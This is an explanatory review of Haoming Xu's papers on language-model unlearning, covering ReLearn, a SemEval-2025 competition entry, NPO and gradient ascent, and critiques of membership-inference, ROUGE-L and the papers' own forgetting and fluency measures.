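# Haoming Xu on what unlearning can and cannot remove from language models

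## What unlearning is and what Xu has written about it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. A large language model is a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict the next word or word fragment (a token). The data to be unlearned might be one person's home address or the text of a copyrighted novel. Haoming Xu, a master's student at Zhejiang University in China, is first author of two papers on the subject. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method and a set of measures. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry in an unlearning competition.

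### Why anyone wants it

The demand for unlearning began with privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right, with exceptions, to make companies delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take the article to cover trained models as well as datasets, though Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this reading is still in dispute. If it is right, a company that receives a deletion request has to deal with its model too. Scrapping a model trained on data from thousands of people or more because one of them objects would be extreme. Training a new model without that person's data would meet the request, but it would take a huge amount of computing, and the company would have to do it again for the next request. Handling requests in batches would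 reduce the number of retraining runs, but each run would still take as much computing.

In *ReLearn*, Xu and colleagues also cite copyright as a reason to develop unlearning, pointing to the New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI. The legal position is unsettled. Xiaoyu Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey Haoming Xu did not co-write, report that Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024 and that the company later had the decision set aside in court. Some researchers also want to remove dangerous knowledge. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, mention help with biological weapons. Haoming Xu's two papers base the case for unlearning on privacy and copyright.

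### The model that never saw the data

Unlearning research divides the training data into a forget set, whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, whose content it should keep. The retrained model is what a developer would get by training again from scratch without the forget set. The forget set cannot have influenced this model, so researchers, including Xu and colleagues in *ReLearn*, treat it as the ideal.

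The strict version of this ideal is exact unlearning, which requires the unlearning procedure to yield the same distribution of parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) as retraining would. The requirement is about a distribution because training involves randomness, so two runs on the same data produce different parameters. Matching the retrained model's answers on a finite list of questions is not enough. Some methods achieve exactness through preparation during training. The developer splits the data into portions and stores intermediate copies of the model, then restarts from a copy that predates the unwanted data. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that this is no use for a model whose training has already finished. Most other work, including both of Haoming Xu's papers, is approximate unlearning, which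 adjusts the existing parameters to try to bring the model close to the retrained one.

It is usually impossible to check how close an unlearned model is to one retrained without the data. Retraining a large language model just for comparison is infeasible, and outside auditors rarely have access to the training data. Researchers get around this with small synthetic tests. TOFU, a common one, consists of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors. A researcher first trains an existing model on all 200, then tries to make it forget, say, 10% of them. Training a second copy of the original model on only the other 90% takes little compute, so the researcher has a reference model to compare against.

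TOFU also provides a clearly defined forget set, which a real request may not. People who want a company's model to forget them do not provide a list of the training documents they appear in, so the developer has to assemble one. Xiaoyu Xu and colleagues warn that a convenient forget set can leave out records that contributed to what the model learned.

### Absent from the output, or absent from the model

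"Forgotten" can mean that the model does not output the information, or that the model does not contain it, meaning that the forget set no longer has any influence on the parameters. Bogen and colleagues call the first aim targeted suppression and the second targeted removal, and consider them fundamentally different goals.

Removing the influence of data from a model does not guarantee that related outputs will stop, or vice versa. If a developer deletes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and retrains an image generator from scratch, the removal is complete, but the new model may still produce something that looks like Spiderman because such models generalise beyond their training examples. Conversely, a filter that blocks an email address from appearing in answers does not change the model's parameters. Xiaoyu Xu and colleagues use the term "behavioral suppression"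 for blocking an output while the influence behind it remains potentially recoverable, and they hold that a refusal alone does not establish removal. The law may also treat the two outcomes differently, since a GDPR deletion request might have nothing to do with what the model outputs.

Xu and colleagues use both senses in *ReLearn*. In the introduction, they call for techniques that remove unauthorised knowledge from a model's parameters. Their formal definition, however, covers only the model's output: its answers to forget-set questions must differ from the original answers, its answers to retain-set questions must stay the same, and it must keep its general performance and coherence. They also name the retrained model as the ideal, which is a stricter standard because that model contains none of the forget set's influence. It does not fit the formal definition perfectly, since it could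 still answer a forget-set question correctly by inference from other data or by a lucky guess. Much of the disagreement over Haoming Xu's claims depends on which of these standards one applies.

### Gradient ascent, NPO and the terms that limit damage

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplied along a whole answer, these give p(y | x), the probability of answer y to question x. Ordinary training reduces a quantity called the loss, −log p(y | x), and so makes the training answers more likely. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set:

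minimise the average of log p(y | x) over the forget set

The idea is that running the training backwards on those examples should roughly undo it. But log p falls towards minus infinity as p approaches zero, so the procedure can always lower it further. Zhang and colleagues show, for a simple classifier, that the parameter updates stay about the same size even after the model has stopped predicting the unwanted answer, so the model keeps drifting. In their TOFU experiments, the model's usefulness soon fell to zero and it produced gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

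They proposed Negative Preference Optimization, or NPO, as the remedy. It derives from a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which a human judge has preferred. NPO drops the preferred answer and keeps only a dispreferred one, for which it uses the original answer from the forget set. Let r be the current probability of that answer divided by its probability under the original model, and let β be a positive setting that the developer chooses. Then NPO is:

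minimise (2/β) × the average of log(1 + r^β) over the forget set

At the start, r equals 1. As r falls towards zero, the loss falls towards its minimum of zero. The gradient, which determines how training changes the parameters, points in the same direction for NPO as for gradient ascent on each example, but NPO multiplies it by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This factor is 1 at the start. With β set to 1, it falls to about 0.02 once the answer is a hundred times less likely than at the start. If β is close to zero, the factor barely shrinks and NPO behaves much like gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove, under their theoretical assumptions, that NPO approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent, but they suspect that some divergence is unavoidable in any method that tries to reverse training.

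Haoming Xu's papers classify both methods as reverse optimization, which is training that lowers the probability of the original answers. Neither formula contains a term for what the model should output instead. The papers favour positive optimization instead, which is ordinary training towards new, harmless answers.

Because the forget set shares words, grammar and facts with everything else the model has learned, lowering its probabilities tends to do harm elsewhere. Developers try to contain this with two additions. Retain-set training runs ordinary training on the retain set at the same time, so that the right answers there stay likely. A KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) compares the model's predictions on the retain set with those of the original model and charges a cost for any difference. It is the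 more conservative of the two, since it tries to keep the probabilities of all the possible next tokens where they were and not just that of the correct one. For the competition, Xu and colleagues combined the pieces in a weighted sum:

total loss = a × NPO loss + b × retain-set loss + c × KL penalty

The weights a, b and c set how strongly training pushes the model to forget and how strongly it pushes the model to keep its other knowledge. Xiaoyu Xu and colleagues describe most optimization-based unlearning as a version of this sum. But a retain set is only a sample of what a developer wants to keep, and the added terms don't directly protect knowledge outside it.

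### How researchers score the result

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a model. It is the exponential of the average of −log p per token, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If every token in a text has a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10. Researchers compute perplexity on a model's own answers as a stand-in for fluency and treat lower values as better.

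ROUGE-L recall compares an answer with a reference text by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, though not necessarily side by side, and dividing its length by the length of the reference. For example, the reference "born in Lima on 4 May 1970" has seven words. The answer "the author was born in Lima in 1970" matches four of them in order (born, in, Lima, 1970), so it scores 0.57. After unlearning, researchers want low scores on the forget set and high ones on the retain set.

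A membership inference attack guesses whether a given text was in the training data, using the model's probabilities instead of its answers. The simplest kind uses only the model's loss on the text, since models tend to have a lower loss on what they trained on. Researchers grade the attack by running it on training texts and unseen texts and computing the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the attack ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

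When this test is applied to unlearning, the training texts are the forget set. A high AUC then suggests under-forgetting, meaning the model still retains some of the forget set. An AUC near zero means the model finds the forget set less predictable than text it has never seen, which Xu and colleagues treat as a sign of over-forgetting. A model retrained without the forget set would have seen neither group of texts, so its AUC should be about 0.5 if the groups are otherwise alike. The competition converted the AUC into an MIA score between 0 and 1. The figures in the team's report fit the formula 1 − |2 × AUC − 1|, which gives 1 when the AUC is 0.5 and 0 when it is 0 or 1.

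### Xu's papers and what they claim

Xu's personal website lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from Harbin Institute of Technology, from 2021 to 2025, and a master's in software engineering at Zhejiang University that began in 2025. Xu's published views on unlearning come from two co-written papers. *ReLearn* appeared in February 2025, and Xu and colleagues presented it that July at ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics. It has ten authors, and Xu shares first authorship with Ningyuan Zhao. The competition report, from March 2025, has nine authors, six of them equal first authors; their team came second of 26. People outside the teams can't tell which of the papers' arguments are Xu's own.

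Xu seems to have written no later paper on unlearning. As of early December 2026, the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, lists only these two on its author page for *Haoming Xu*. Xu's first-author papers from 2026 are about how stable a model's beliefs are, rather than unlearning. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that confidence measured one question at a time can hide brittle beliefs. On 995 questions that a model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, misleading context cut its accuracy to 33.8%. In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) study when a model should revise or keep its beliefs over a long interaction.

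The two unlearning papers make three claims between them. One is that the common scores do not show real forgetting. *ReLearn* makes this claim about ROUGE-L and perplexity, and the competition report extends it to membership inference, even though the team's own model had a nearly perfect result on that test in local experiments.

They also claim that reverse optimization damages models. They say that lowering the probability of the original answers without giving the model an alternative leads to repetitive or incoherent text, and that the remedy is some positive signal about what a good answer looks like.

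The last claim is in the competition report, where Xu and colleagues attribute the field's troubles to the lack of a clearly defined unlearning objective that applies everywhere. They want researchers to focus on "on-demand unlearning" and robust evaluation to serve practical policy needs, and not to overload unlearning with further goals, such as resistance to relearning attacks, in which brief further training restores the supposedly unlearned knowledge. This position is much easier to accept if unlearning only has to change what a model outputs than if it has to change what the model contains.

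## Whether overlap and membership-inference scores show forgetting

Xu and colleagues base much of their case against the usual scores on their own competition entry. In local experiments, it had a nearly perfect membership-inference score but produced strings of sixes in response to questions. In the official evaluation, its membership-inference score was close to zero.

### The competition and the merged model

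*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes an unlearning competition held as part of SemEval, an annual series of competitions in language processing. The organisers fine-tuned two versions of OLMo, a language model whose training data are public, to memorise 1,387 short documents: 393 synthetic short stories, 405 synthetic biographies with invented phone numbers, email addresses and Social Security numbers, and 589 real biographies from Wikipedia. They put half of each kind in the forget set and half in the retain set. Teams submitted code instead of finished models, and the organisers ran it on documents they had kept private. All the scores below are for the larger version, which has 7 billion parameters.

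To test memory, the organisers gave the model the start of a document and scored its continuation by ROUGE-L, and they also asked it questions and counted exact matches with the expected answer, ignoring capitalisation. Three kinds of document, two tests and two sets gave twelve scores. For the forget set, where lower scores are better, they used one minus the score. The task aggregate is the harmonic mean of the twelve, so it is zero if any of them is zero. The final score is the ordinary average of the task aggregate, the MIA score and the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. To exclude models that unlearning had badly damaged, the organisers disqualified any whose MMLU accuracy fell below 0.371, three quarters of its value before unlearning.

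Xu and colleagues trained two models on the weighted sum of NPO loss, retain-set loss and KL penalty, with different weights and batch sizes. One over-forgot and the other under-forgot. In both cases they trained only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and they then combined the two adapters by TIES-Merging, which has three steps:

1. Trim: keep the largest changes in each adapter (the team kept 80%) and set the rest to zero.
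2. Elect signs: for each parameter, decide whether the merged change should be positive or negative, according to which direction has the greater total size.
3. Average: take the mean of the non-zero changes that have the elected sign and ignore the others.

If one adapter raises a parameter by 0.3 and the other lowers it by 0.1, TIES-Merging keeps the full 0.3, whereas plain averaging gives 0.1. The team's local final score was 0.806 with TIES-Merging and 0.244 with a plain linear merge.

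### A perfect score and a broken model

The MIA score is 1 minus twice the distance between the AUC and 0.5. The over-forgetting model had an AUC of 0.022, so its score was about 0.04. The under-forgetting model had an AUC of 0.818 and a score of about 0.36. The merged model had an AUC of 0.501 and a score of almost exactly 1.

Yet when Xu and colleagues asked the merged model for the email address of someone in the forget set, it answered "6 6 6" and went on repeating the digit. It gave the same answer when they asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. They also wrote 50 common-knowledge questions in the style of the forget-set questions, and accuracy on these fell from 0.88 before unlearning to 0.35 after it. The drop may overstate the general damage, because the sample is small and the questions resemble what the model had learned to suppress, but it is far too big to be noise. The MMLU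 score hardly changed, falling from 0.494 before unlearning to 0.480 for the merged model. One likely reason is that MMLU is multiple choice, so a model can do well without being able to write a sentence.

The membership test missed the collapse because it only compares two groups of texts. If a model becomes equally bad at predicting the forget set and unseen text, the AUC is 0.5. The AUC can also be 0.5 when individual forget-set texts don't look like unseen text. Suppose half the forget set is still more predictable than every unseen text and the other half is less predictable than every unseen text. A forget-set text is then more predictable in exactly half of the comparisons, so the AUC is 0.5, although the model has memorised half the forget set and over-forgotten the rest. Merging an over-forgetting model with an under-forgetting one could plausibly produce some of this, but the team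 did not publish the per-text losses needed to check.

The competition's organisers saw the same failure when they ran standard unlearning methods on its benchmark in *LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025). Gradient ascent brought the AUC from 1 down to the desired 0.5 faster than any other method. But the model's ROUGE-L and question-answering scores fell to zero on both the retain and forget sets, and its MMLU score dropped more than with any other method. The organisers used the same data and models as Xu and colleagues but had no stake in that team's argument.

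AILS-NTUA, the National Technical University of Athens team that won the competition, had even less reason to find fault with the score. The team trained the model on small chunks of the forget set, lowering the probability of each forget-set example while training normally on seven retain-set examples. Its official MIA score was 0.847. In *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Premptis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025), the team reports that its model frequently gave incoherent responses, even to general queries, and often got stuck repeating the number 10.

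### Two readings of 0.048

The merged model's MIA score of 0.048 in the official evaluation does not by itself show whether the model forgot too little or too much, because the formula discards the direction of the error. The AUC was 0.476 away from 0.5, so it was either 0.976, which would be under-forgetting, or 0.024, which would be over-forgetting. The organisers, Ramakrishna and colleagues, assume under-forgetting when they take the score as a sign that the information had not completely left the model's parameters. Neither they nor Xu and colleagues report which value the AUC had.

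The indirect evidence leans towards over-forgetting. The official task aggregate of 0.944 is close to the 0.968 of the team's over-forgetting model and far from the 0.659 of its under-forgetting one. The organisers built the membership test from the Wikipedia biographies, on which the official model's ROUGE-L was about 0.01. When Premptis and colleagues trained the original OLMo on the retain set alone, it scored about 0.20 on the forget-set biographies just by writing in the right style, so a model that scores 0.01 is probably not writing biographies at all. But this evidence is not conclusive, since in *LUME* NPO pushed the output scores towards zero while its AUC stayed high.

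Xu and colleagues suggest that differences between the local and official data caused the gap. That is plausible, because the measure is very sensitive. Premptis and colleagues' AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.29 when they increased training from four passes over each chunk to seven. A team that tunes its settings until the AUC is 0.501 on one dataset has little reason to expect the same score on another.

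The team also had something to gain from discrediting the membership-inference score. Its official average was 0.487, from 0.944 for the task aggregate, 0.048 for membership inference and 0.471 for MMLU. With the winner's membership-inference score of 0.847, it would have averaged about 0.75 and beaten the winning 0.706. This doesn't make the criticism wrong, and the team's strongest evidence is about a model that scored well. But the team's low membership-inference score was not unfair, because whether the AUC was near 0 or near 1, an attacker could have separated the forget set from unseen text almost perfectly, which should not be possible with a model that never saw either.

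### Why 0.5 may be the wrong target

The target of 0.5 makes sense only if the forget set and the unseen texts are otherwise alike. Xu and colleagues ran the test on the original OLMo, before the organisers fine-tuned it on the competition documents, and got 0.46. They suspect a subtle difference between the two groups of biographies.

Xu and colleagues write that the Wikipedia biographies date from after OLMo's training ended, but Ramakrishna and colleagues write that they took them from Dolma, a text collection that was part of OLMo's training data. Ramakrishna and colleagues are the organisers who built the dataset, so their account is more credible. If it is right, the original OLMo had already been trained on the forget-set biographies once and is not a clean reference. However, earlier exposure should raise the AUC if it has any effect, so a value below 0.5 still points to some other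 difference between the groups.

The retrained model of Premptis and colleagues gives a similar figure, with an AUC of 0.449 and therefore an MIA score of 0.898. It started from the original OLMo, so it too may have seen the biographies in earlier training, but it is the closest published result to an ideal one for this competition. Gradient ascent, one of the official baselines listed in Agrawal and Huang's *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), has an MIA score of 0.912. The model ruined by gradient ascent therefore scored slightly better than the retrained one, although the two scores come from different portions of the data.

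| 7B model | Data | AUC | MIA score | Task aggregate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, over-forgetting | local | 0.022 | 0.045 | 0.968 | 0.431 |
| Xu and colleagues, under-forgetting | local | 0.818 | 0.364 | 0.659 | 0.491 |
| Xu and colleagues, merged | local | 0.501 | 0.997 | 0.939 | 0.480 |
| Xu and colleagues, merged | official | – | 0.048 | 0.944 | 0.471 |
| AILS-NTUA, winner | official | – | 0.847 | 0.827 | 0.443 |
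| Gradient ascent baseline | official | – | 0.912 | 0 | 0.269 |
| AILS-NTUA, retrained | local | 0.449 | 0.898 | 0.844 | – |

The reference point can be much further off than this. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) fine-tuned two small models on two collections of text and retrained each without the forget set. The retrained models' AUCs were 0.473 and 0.474 on scientific abstracts but 0.257 and 0.122 on books. An auditor expecting 0.5 would have failed models that had never been fine-tuned on the forget set. The comparison books came from a different population. When Gulati and Wunder replaced them with unused books from the forget set's pool, one retrained model's AUC rose from 0.257 to 0.523. On that corrected comparison, an aggressive form of gradient ascent scored 0.501, the same as Xu's merged model, and it too had badly damaged the model.

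*KUDA* (2026) compares an unlearned model's membership-inference AUC with that of a retrained model instead of with 0.5. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) warns that the test's results depend on how the two groups of texts are chosen, which limits its use as a standalone measure. Yet it treats a higher AUC as better, under a convention where high values mean that the forget set looks unseen, and counts 0.637 as the best result. Without a retrained model's AUC for comparison, a reader cannot tell whether 0.637 shows good forgetting or the start of over-forgetting.

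### What word overlap and exact matching miss

A simpler defect of ROUGE-L is that it gives every word the same weight. The reference "Isabella Marquez can be contacted via email at [address]" has nine words if the address counts as one. A model that replies with only the address leaks the private information, but it matches one word in nine and scores 0.11, which looks like successful forgetting. Replying "Isabella Marquez can be contacted via email at an address I cannot share" leaks nothing, yet it matches eight of the nine words and scores 0.89.

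The competition's synthetic biographies show the second half of this problem on real outputs. They all follow much the same template, which the retrained model of Premptis and colleagues had learned from the retain set. On forget-set biographies, it wrote fluent sentences with mostly wrong personal details, and its average ROUGE-L was 0.59. The right ROUGE-L target for these documents is therefore well above zero. Because the task aggregate counts lower ROUGE-L as better all the way to zero, the retrained model's aggregate is 0.844, below the 0.939 of Xu's merged model, which answered with sixes.

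The organisers' question-answering test was meant to catch specific facts, but exact matching also has flaws. If the expected birth date is "1988-08-09", the test counts the fact as forgotten when the model answers "9 August 1988" or puts the right date in a full sentence. Xu and colleagues warn more generally that a slight rephrasing can hide knowledge the model still has. An answer of "6 6 6" also counts as perfect forgetting. A right answer, meanwhile, need not come from memory. The retrained model answered about 19% of questions on the forget-set biographies correctly, mainly because one question in five asks for an email address and all the addresses follow the same pattern based on the person's name.

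### Tests of the metrics themselves

These examples show that the scores can fail, but not how often. Two research groups have tried to measure that. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 small models on information about some of TOFU's fictitious authors, varying its format and wording, and 30 others on similar data without that information. They then tested how well each of 12 metrics distinguished the two sets of models. They call this measure faithfulness, and it is again an AUC: the chance that a metric detects more knowledge in a random model that has it than in a random model that doesn't.

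ROUGE scored 0.79, so it ranked roughly one pair in five in the wrong order. Loss-based membership inference scored 0.93, among the best, which suggests that it does measure something about what a model has learned. But its results often changed when Dorna and colleagues rounded the parameters of unlearned models to 4 bits, a common way to save memory. It scored 0.48 out of 1 for stability, against 0.93 for ROUGE. Both metrics also did poorly when the researchers briefly retrained models on the forgotten data. The best metric overall was Extraction Strength, which measures how little of a text is enough for a model to reproduce the rest. Dorna and colleagues advise against relying on membership inference alone.

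Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, repeated the evaluation with 13 metrics on a model that handles images as well as text, and word overlap did much better. BLEU, another overlap measure, ranked first when they combined faithfulness and stability, and ROUGE-L ranked second. ROUGE-L scored 0.87 for faithfulness and loss-based membership inference scored 0.81, the reverse of the order Dorna and colleagues found. Min-K%++, a more elaborate membership test, came last. The most faithful metric, at 0.99, statistically compares the model's answers with those of a retrained model. Chen and colleagues caution that overlap measures may work only where a model's answers are worded similarly to the reference.

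These results do not rebut Xu and colleagues. Both groups measured faithfulness on models trained with or without the information, none of which had been damaged by unlearning. For the stability tests they used unlearned models but excluded any that had lost more than 20% of their usefulness. Those choices suited their question, but they leave out most of the failures that worry Xu and colleagues. Chen and colleagues' separate comparison of unlearning methods does include such failures. There, gradient ascent had the second-best forgetting score and the best score for resisting attempts to recover the knowledge, but its usefulness fell from 0.421 before unlearning to 0.066.

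The scores are therefore useful but, as Xu and colleagues write, not sufficient "alone". They are more reliable for detecting problems than for confirming that unlearning has worked. An AUC far from a retrained model's shows that something has gone wrong, as in the team's official run, but an AUC close to it does not show success. In *ReLearn*, the team proposes replacing ROUGE-L and perplexity with measures of facts lost (KFR), facts kept (KRR) and language quality (LS).

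Gulati and Wunder keep membership inference but add further conditions. They first require a retrained model to have an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55 on the chosen texts, and discard the test if it does not. An unlearned model must then fall in the same range. Its loss must also rise on the forget set by at least half as much as retraining would raise it, and change little on the retain set. Its perplexity on other text may rise by at most 10%. On the scientific abstracts, retraining passed in all three runs, but no version they tried of gradient ascent, NPO or a third method passed every condition. Four of seven gradient-ascent settings would have passed if judged only by average membership scores, although they had multiplied the model's perplexity on the retain set by at least 12. The experiments cover only models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The audit also depends on retraining, so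 it suits only data that a developer added in fine-tuning.

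## Whether models should be taught new answers instead of having old ones suppressed

Xu and colleagues attribute the gibberish to reverse optimization, which lowers the probability of one answer and thereby raises the probability of others, without controlling which ones. They propose ReLearn as an alternative.

### The probability seesaw

Xu and colleagues compared the five most likely next tokens before and after unlearning and found what they call a "probability seesaw". Training first lowers the top token's probability, so the runner-up takes its place. In their example from Meta's open model Llama 2, the original model's second choice became the NPO model's first choice. This doesn't help if the runner-up is also sensitive. As training continues to suppress likely tokens, probability spreads to random ones, as it did in their gradient-ascent model. Google's smaller Gemma model had one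 dominant token and no strong runner-up, so that token's probability went directly to random tokens.

The runner-up rises because of how language models compute probabilities. The model gives each token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. A step of gradient ascent lowers the target token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and A belongs to the unwanted answer. If the scores could change freely, one step of size 1 would leave A at 0.438, B at 0.441 and C at 0.120. B would overtake A and gain about seven times as much probability as C.

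This arithmetic doesn't explain the gibberish, because further steps would put nearly all the probability on B, which might be a sensible word. The gibberish probably arises because every token's score depends on the same parameters, so pushing one score down without limit distorts the rest. The probability also doesn't always stay spread out. One of the team's two datasets, KnowUnDo, contains questions and answers that OpenAI's GPT-4 generated about sensitive information. On this dataset, a gradient-ascent model repeated "at", and its answers had a perplexity of 1.33, which means it typically gave its own tokens a probability of about 0.75. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory needs more work.

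Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) give separate evidence for the runner-up problem, which they call the squeezing effect, in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*. They asked an NPO-trained model which language a fictitious author writes in. It answered "She mainly writes in English", a paraphrase of the supposedly forgotten fact that scored only 0.20 on ROUGE-L. To see whether this was typical, they sampled many answers from the original model and sorted them by probability. Both gradient ascent and NPO at first raised the probability of the most likely alternatives, which were also the closest in meaning to the original answer. Gradient ascent later collapsed, while NPO kept favouring the paraphrases.

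Other papers make the same complaint about missing guidance. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists the lack of an explicit positive signal as a weakness of NPO, and *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) criticises a weighted form of gradient ascent for its poor control over the answers a model gives after unlearning.

### How ReLearn replaces an answer

Ordinary training towards a new answer raises that answer's probability instead of pushing the old one down directly. If C belongs to a harmless replacement, one step towards C raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.31 and lowers A to 0.41 and B to 0.28. The old answer becomes less likely even though the loss has no term for it.

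One forget-set question in ReLearn asks for the email address of Isabella Marquez, a fictional person, and the original answer gives it. Xu and colleagues turn such a pair into training data in five steps, using DeepSeek-V3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to write the new text:

1. Vary the question. DeepSeek-V3 writes a simple rewording ("Can you tell me Isabella Marquez's email address?"), a version with context (her professional account at XYZ Corporation), a noisy version ("WhaT iz Isabella Marquez's email addres?") and a version with altered logic, which asks what contact information she has that includes her email address. The variety is meant to stop the forgetting from depending on one wording.
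2. Write new answers. Each has to be relevant but deliberately vague, without the original details or any new sensitive ones.
3. Check the answers. A language model reasons step by step about whether each answer leaks private information. If it finds a risk, DeepSeek-V3 writes another answer.
4. Add sentence completions. The team splits answers in two, so that the model learns to continue "Isabella Marquez can be reached through" with "conventional electronic communication channels". This guards against forgetting that works only in question-and-answer format.
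5. Add generic data. The team mixes in unrelated questions from two public datasets, in a 1:1 ratio with the new forget data, to protect general abilities.

The model then trains on a sum of three parts with equal weights:

total loss = ordinary loss on the new and generic data + ordinary loss on the retain set + KL penalty on the retain set

The last two parts are the same protections that the team later used with NPO in the competition. Only the forgetting part differs.

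Vague answers can still leak information. One published replacement states that people can reach Marquez by electronic message "using a standard address format associated with her name". This is a strong hint, since the original address consists of her name. The safety check also applies a general privacy rule instead of comparing the answer with the forget set. It treats birth dates and awards as public, so it would pass an answer that repeated an award the model was supposed to forget.

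Writing the new data cost about $0.42 per dataset, and for KnowUnDo the whole process took about four hours. But these datasets are small, and Xu and colleagues say the cost of synthesizing data could make the method hard to use at scale.

### The new measures and the main results

Knowledge Forgetting Rate (KFR) and Knowledge Retention Rate (KRR) count facts instead of words. For each question, DeepSeek-V3 extracts key entities, such as names, places and email addresses, from the reference answer and the model's answer. Entity coverage is the share of the reference's entities that also appear in the model's answer. A second, smaller model judges whether the two answers contradict each other.

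- KFR is the share of forget-set questions with entity coverage below 0.3 or a contradiction.
- KRR is the share of retain-set questions with entity coverage above 0.3 and no contradiction.

The Linguistic Score (LS) combines perplexity (PPL) with two vocabulary statistics that researchers have used to study the language of Alzheimer's patients. Brunet's index (BI) is N raised to the power V^−0.165, where N is the number of words and V the number of different words. A lower BI means a more varied vocabulary. Honoré's statistic (HS) rises with the share of words that occur only once. LS is the harmonic mean of 1/(1 + PPL), 1/(1 + BI) and HS/(1 + HS), so a higher LS is better.

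Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, rate the answers' fluency and relevance from 1 to 5. The table gives their results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, including the ratings of its answers to forget-set questions.

| Dataset | Method | KFR | KRR | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowUnDo | Gradient ascent + retain-set training | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
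| KnowUnDo | NPO + retain-set training | 0.99 | 0.45 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| KnowUnDo | NPO + KL penalty | 0.82 | 0.35 | 4.65 | 3.49 |
| KnowUnDo | ReLearn | 0.88 | 0.74 | 4.94 | 4.10 |
| TOFU | Gradient ascent + retain-set training | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| TOFU | NPO + retain-set training | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| TOFU | NPO + KL penalty | 0.68 | 0.35 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| TOFU | ReLearn | 0.81 | 0.98 | 4.76 | 3.55 |

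ReLearn forgets somewhat less than the strongest suppression method, but it retains far more knowledge and writes readable answers. Blind ratings by three volunteers showed the same pattern. ReLearn scored 4.30 out of 5 for forgetting, compared with 4.94 for gradient ascent. But it scored 4.72 for relevance and 4.90 for fluency, while gradient ascent scored 1.04 and 1.02.

On TOFU, Xu and colleagues measure retention with questions from the model's training data, and ReLearn scores 0.98, above the original model's 0.94. On KnowUnDo they use separate validation questions, which the original model had learned but the unlearning stage did not train on, and KRR falls from 0.98 to 0.74. On Gemma it falls to 0.66. So teaching new answers also damages knowledge that the retain set doesn't cover, though less than their versions of gradient ascent and NPO do.

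### Where the new measures fail

KFR does not distinguish forgetting from collapse. Output that just repeats "at" contains none of the expected entities, so it counts as perfect forgetting, which is why gradient ascent scores 1.00. Xu and colleagues avoid being misled by reading KFR alongside the other measures, but on its own it has the same flaw they found in ROUGE-L. The 0.3 threshold also permits partial leaks. If a reference answer has four key entities and the model reveals only the home address, coverage is 0.25 and the question counts as forgotten.

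The same threshold makes KRR easy to pass. In the original model's answer, a fictional author called Marco Rossi was nominated for a prize for his "vivid portrayal of historical Italian settings". After ReLearn, the answer had the right prize but attributed the nomination to a blend of "historical and psychological horror". The matching prize alone puts entity coverage at about half, so the answer passes unless the second model detects a contradiction.

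A more basic problem with LS is that it mostly reflects perplexity unless the output is very repetitive, and Xu and colleagues themselves call perplexity misleading. The formula simplifies to 3/(3 + PPL + BI + 1/HS). HS is above 400 in all but one of the sample answers they print, which makes 1/HS negligible. Brunet's index (BI) does detect repetition, since it is 128 for 128 repetitions of "at" and around 6 to 8 for normal sentences. On Gemma, gradient ascent with a KL penalty had an LS of 0.13 and a fluency rating of 1.04, while ReLearn had an LS of 0.08 and a fluency rating of 4.87. The broken model scored higher on LS than the fluent one because ReLearn's perplexity was about twice as high.

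The evaluation also partly overlaps with the method. DeepSeek-V3 both writes the training answers and extracts the entities used for scoring, so a sensitive detail that it tends to overlook could survive in the training data and go uncounted. GPT-4o's instructions describe a good answer as relevant "without necessarily providing a precise or fully detailed response", which is close to what ReLearn trains for. The volunteers' ratings make it unlikely that these choices created the whole advantage. Xu and colleagues concede that their measures have limited sensitivity to subtle differences in knowledge.

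### An outside comparison

*Decouple to Forget* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses ReLearn as a baseline for its own method and adopts ReLearn's measures. It reports a KFR of 0.92 and a KRR of 0.82 for ReLearn on TOFU, and 0.82 for both on KnowUnDo. Xu and colleagues found less forgetting and more retention on TOFU, and the reverse on KnowUnDo.

The ReLearn results are not a clean replication. The perplexities on KnowUnDo match those in the original paper to the second decimal place, which would be unlikely in a fresh run with randomly sampled answers. The same perplexities and Linguistic Scores also appear for a different method on TOFU, which looks like a copying error.

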